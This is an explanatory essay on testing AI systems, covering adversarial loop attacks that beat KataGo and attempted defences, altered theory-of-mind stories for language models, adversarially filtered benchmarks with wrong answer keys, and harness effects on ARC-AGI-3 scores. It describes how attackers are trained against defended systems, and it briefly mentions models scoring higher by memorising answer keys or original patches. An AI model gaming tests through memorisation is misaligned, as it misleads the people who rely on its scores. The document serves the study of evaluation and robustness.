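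Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others in later versions of KataGo. In one of the others, KataGo learned to resist an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo, over nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024) compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity.

The other defence tested a theory about the cause. KataGo's convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, and Wu suspected that it counts a group's adjacent empty points by adding up tallies from stone to stone. If the group forms a loop, the tally might keep circulating and count the same points again. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly.

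| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | New loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | Attack without loops | 512 | 91% |
| Loop positions in training, May 2024 | New loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
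| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer (a new program) | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always lost when KataGo searched 4,096 visits. But 512 visits is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. Training that attacker also took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo.

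The transformer's losses also rule out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Even the original program, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does may never reach the positions that would correct its mistake.

Mixing the two types of network helps somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a hybrid that significantly reduced the success rate of a loop attack from its previous average of 70%. Tseng and colleagues call the hybrid more robust but still vulnerable to some loop positions.

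Defending against a known attack took little effort in all these experiments. A developer who reports that a system now resists every published attack may therefore have shown only that it is tuned to those attacks. To find out whether the weakness is gone, somebody has to train a new attacker against the defended system, just as a good interrogator asks new questions after hearing the answers.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Groups can differ in size, shape and the number of empty points they share, which creates too many combinations to cover with examples.

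### Whether KataGo can play Go

A sceptic could say that KataGo doesn't really know how to play. Judging whether a group can escape capture is a basic skill in Go, and a person can explain the defence against the loop attack to a novice. Wu observes that people often grasp the idea from a few examples, while a network needs enough examples to cover the variations. After training on old kinds of loop, KataGo still kept losing to new ones. In Firestone's terms, this looks more like a gap in competence than a slip in performance. The aim of Go is also to beat any opponent, including one who has studied your weaknesses.

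KataGo's defenders can answer that no human champion has faced such an attack. The attacking program trained for the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics processor, against a fixed version of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. That version lost to the same trick a thousand times, whereas a champion would work out what was happening after losing three games to it. If researchers could keep a champion from learning and search for her blind spots as persistently, they might find some too.

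Ordinary matches still favour KataGo. In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, won two of three games against it with a head start of two stones. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers gave him the handicap because humans can no longer compete with the top programs. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it nine stones. Although the versions differed, the contrast suggests that knowing the trick helped far more than being the best player in the world.

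Both sides could accept Wu's description, in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, of strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the work on defences, now says "typically superhuman". Loops pose little risk to a student who reviews ordinary games with KataGo, but a considerable one to someone who bets money on it against strangers who can read about the attack.

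### Small changes to stories about belief

A tester can sometimes make a language model fail without training an attacker, by changing a few words in a familiar question. The best-known dispute over this method concerns theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know and believe. In a standard test, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. Answering that Sam expects chocolate requires separating her belief from the truth.

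In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski released a paper called "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models". He reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the theory-of-mind tasks it was given, about as many as nine-year-old children.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in "Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks". He made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. In other versions Sam could not read, or had filled the bag herself. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. These alterations apply the same check as changing 23 to 24 in a sum, because a model that has learned how the usual story ends will still give the usual answer.

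Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. This makes sense if the claim is that a model works out beliefs from what each character has seen, because such a model would not ignore a transparent bag. It makes less sense if the claim is that the model usually predicts beliefs correctly in ordinary stories, where most bags are opaque.

Kosinski used a stricter test in the version he published in 2024. Each of the 40 tasks had eight scenarios, including ones in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit for a task only if it solved all eight. GPT-3.5 fell to 20%, but GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the results of six-year-olds in earlier studies. All-or-nothing scoring makes these figures lower than the share of scenarios answered correctly. If errors are independent, a model that solves 82% of scenarios will complete only about 20%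 of the tasks (0.82^8 ≈ 0.20), and one that solves 96% will complete about 72%. The comparison with children is loose, because standard studies do not require a child to get eight matched stories right to earn a point.

### Why altered questions need a human baseline

Ullman assumed that people would cope with his changes. James Strachan and colleagues checked this in "Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans" (2024), which compared three language models with 1,907 people. They confirmed that GPT models did badly on altered false-belief stories. But the 757 people who were given the alterations failed half of them too.

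Without this comparison, testers can't tell how much of a model's failure comes from a missing ability and how much from a confusing question. One way to separate them is to subtract the drop in human scores from the drop in the model's:

excess drop = (model's standard score − model's altered score) − (people's standard score − people's altered score).

Suppose a model scores 95% on the standard stories and 50% on the altered ones. If people's scores fall from 95% to 90%, the model's drop is 40 percentage points larger than theirs, and the alteration has probably exposed a weakness particular to the model. If people's scores fall to 55%, the difference is only five points, and the altered stories may simply be hard to follow.

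A human baseline doesn't explain why people or models failed, and the two could make the same mistake for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues point out that readers may have stuck to the familiar story or may not have thought about what transparency implies. Participants also need a reason to read carefully, since a bored one who skims the word "transparent" will look like a model that failed to use it.

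The same study found both kinds of error in another test, which uses stories where someone accidentally says something tactless. In one story, a visitor calls her friend's curtains horrible, and readers have to judge whether she knew they were new. GPT-4 did poorly because it tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it always answered correctly that she didn't know. GPT-4's low score was therefore a false fail caused by the wording of the question. Meta's LLaMA2 had beaten people on the original version, but its high score was a false pass, because it tended to say that speakers didn't know even in new stories where they did.

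Later tests made the stories harder instead of only changing a detail. "Explore Theory of Mind" (Melanie Sclar and colleagues, 2024) used a program to search for story structures that language models got wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on the resulting questions fell as low as 9%. "The Decrypto Benchmark" (Andrei Lupu and colleagues, 2025) adapted classic experiments to a word-guessing game and found that the leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse than older ones. By contrast, GPT-5 gave many correct answers to the Strange Stories that Zhao and colleagues used.

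These results are compatible, because a model can handle well-known kinds of story and still fail when someone searches for difficult ones. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. A fair test of those models would use new alterations, since Ullman's have been public for more than three years and may well be in their training data.

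### Questions that models have already failed

Test designers can also select questions by trying them on models first. Yixin Nie and colleagues did this for Adversarial NLI (2020), which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Paid writers saw a passage and tried to write a statement that a language model would classify wrongly. Other people checked the writers' answers, and the researchers trained a stronger model on the results before the next round. After three rounds, they had a test that was much harder for models than earlier tests.

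Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, applied the idea to expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for shares of a $500,000 prize pool by writing difficult questions with short, checkable answers. Leading models tried each question first, and generally only the questions they got wrong went on to human reviewers. The final exam has 2,500 questions. Early scores were very low, partly because the organisers had removed questions that those models could answer.

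The reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if doing so would take more than about five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, all of which decayed almost at once, and in theory the element would be a solid in bulk. The exam's organisers later had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers.

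### How filtering collects wrong answers

An exam that keeps only the questions models fail can have many wrong answer keys, even if its writers were careful, because a model is marked wrong on a question with a wrong key however capable it is. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models used for filtering solve 80% of the 950 sound questions but never match a wrong key. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 47 of those remain, and 51% of the exam's questions have wrong keys.

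In general, if a share w of the keys is wrong and the models solve a share s of the sound questions, then

share of survivors with wrong keys = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s)).

Better filtering models therefore leave a worse exam unless someone checks the remaining questions. In the 95% example, a system that knew every correct answer would score only 49%. A system could score higher by memorising the answer key, like the models that passed unfair software tests because they remembered the original patch.

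Models sometimes match a wrong key, because they can share the writer's misconception. If they matched 10 of the 50 wrong keys in the first example, 40 of the 230 surviving questions (17%) would be faulty. Ambiguous questions cause the same problem as wrong keys, since a model may give a defensible answer that the writer did not have in mind.

The figures for Humanity's Last Exam suggest that even a low rate of wrong answer keys among all the questions tried can lead to a high rate among those that get past the models. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to get a question past the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. If 18% of those 13,000 had wrong keys, that would be 2,340 questions, or about 3% of all attempts. This is only a rough guide, because the attempts included revised versions of the same question, reviewers later rejected many of the 13,000, and the 18% applies only to some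 subjects.

Designers can reduce this problem by asking independent experts to answer every question that passes the filter without seeing the answer key. This takes far more work than a five-minute review, but the filter leaves fewer questions to check.

### Different mistakes or fewer mistakes

In "What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected to adversarial filtering, arguing that defeating current models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Filtering can remove questions about essential skills that the filtering model already has, so the remaining questions no longer represent the task. A new model can also rank higher by making different mistakes from the filtering model rather than fewer.

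Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, and a test designer keeps only the 100 that A failed. A now scores zero. If B's failures are unrelated to A's, B fails about ten of those 100 and scores about 90%. Someone who saw only the filtered test would think B was far better.

Jason Phang and colleagues used 18 different models to filter test questions in "Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair" (2021). Stronger filtering models made the tests harder, but the ranking of the models being tested could change considerably with the choice of filter. The filters also kept an unusually large share of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

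Douwe Kiela and colleagues had defended the approach in "Dynabench" (2021), which describes a platform where people try to fool models. They argued that models were mastering fixed tests within months but still making simple mistakes in use, so a test needs people who keep looking for new mistakes. Using several different models to filter the questions makes the test less dependent on any one model's mistakes. They conceded that a filter can't account for future models, but thought a varied group of good models was a reasonable approximation.

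The defence is convincing if the purpose is to find weaknesses, because a developer who wants to know what to fix should look at questions that models fail. Bowman and Dahl's objection holds for ranking models and for estimating how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because the filter has changed the mix of questions. A random sample of questions taken before filtering, with checked answers, would provide that estimate.

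### A game player that lost its thoughts

A test's conditions can also make a system fail, even if no one chooses hostile questions. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

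*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects it to the games) and 99.9% with another. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort on the same set of non-public games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
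| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. With reasoning preserved and long histories summarised, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

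As a measure of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, the 62.7% result is partly a false fail. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and OpenAI's own products, which use both settings, also keep the model's earlier reasoning. The model scored twice as high with no separate reasoning as with a little, which also suggests that the harness lowered its score. With no separate reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

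TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, though on the public games, so the settings alone do not produce a near-perfect score.

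ARC Prize has reason to keep the lower score, because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down. A common interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. The 62.7% score is a fair measure of how well a model manages its own notes with a minimal interface. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and names the harness used for each.

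More generous conditions can create the opposite problem. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools, so results from that harness measure the model and its tools together. Astra's near-perfect score with the Provider Adapter also comes from games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the score makes Astra a general intelligence.
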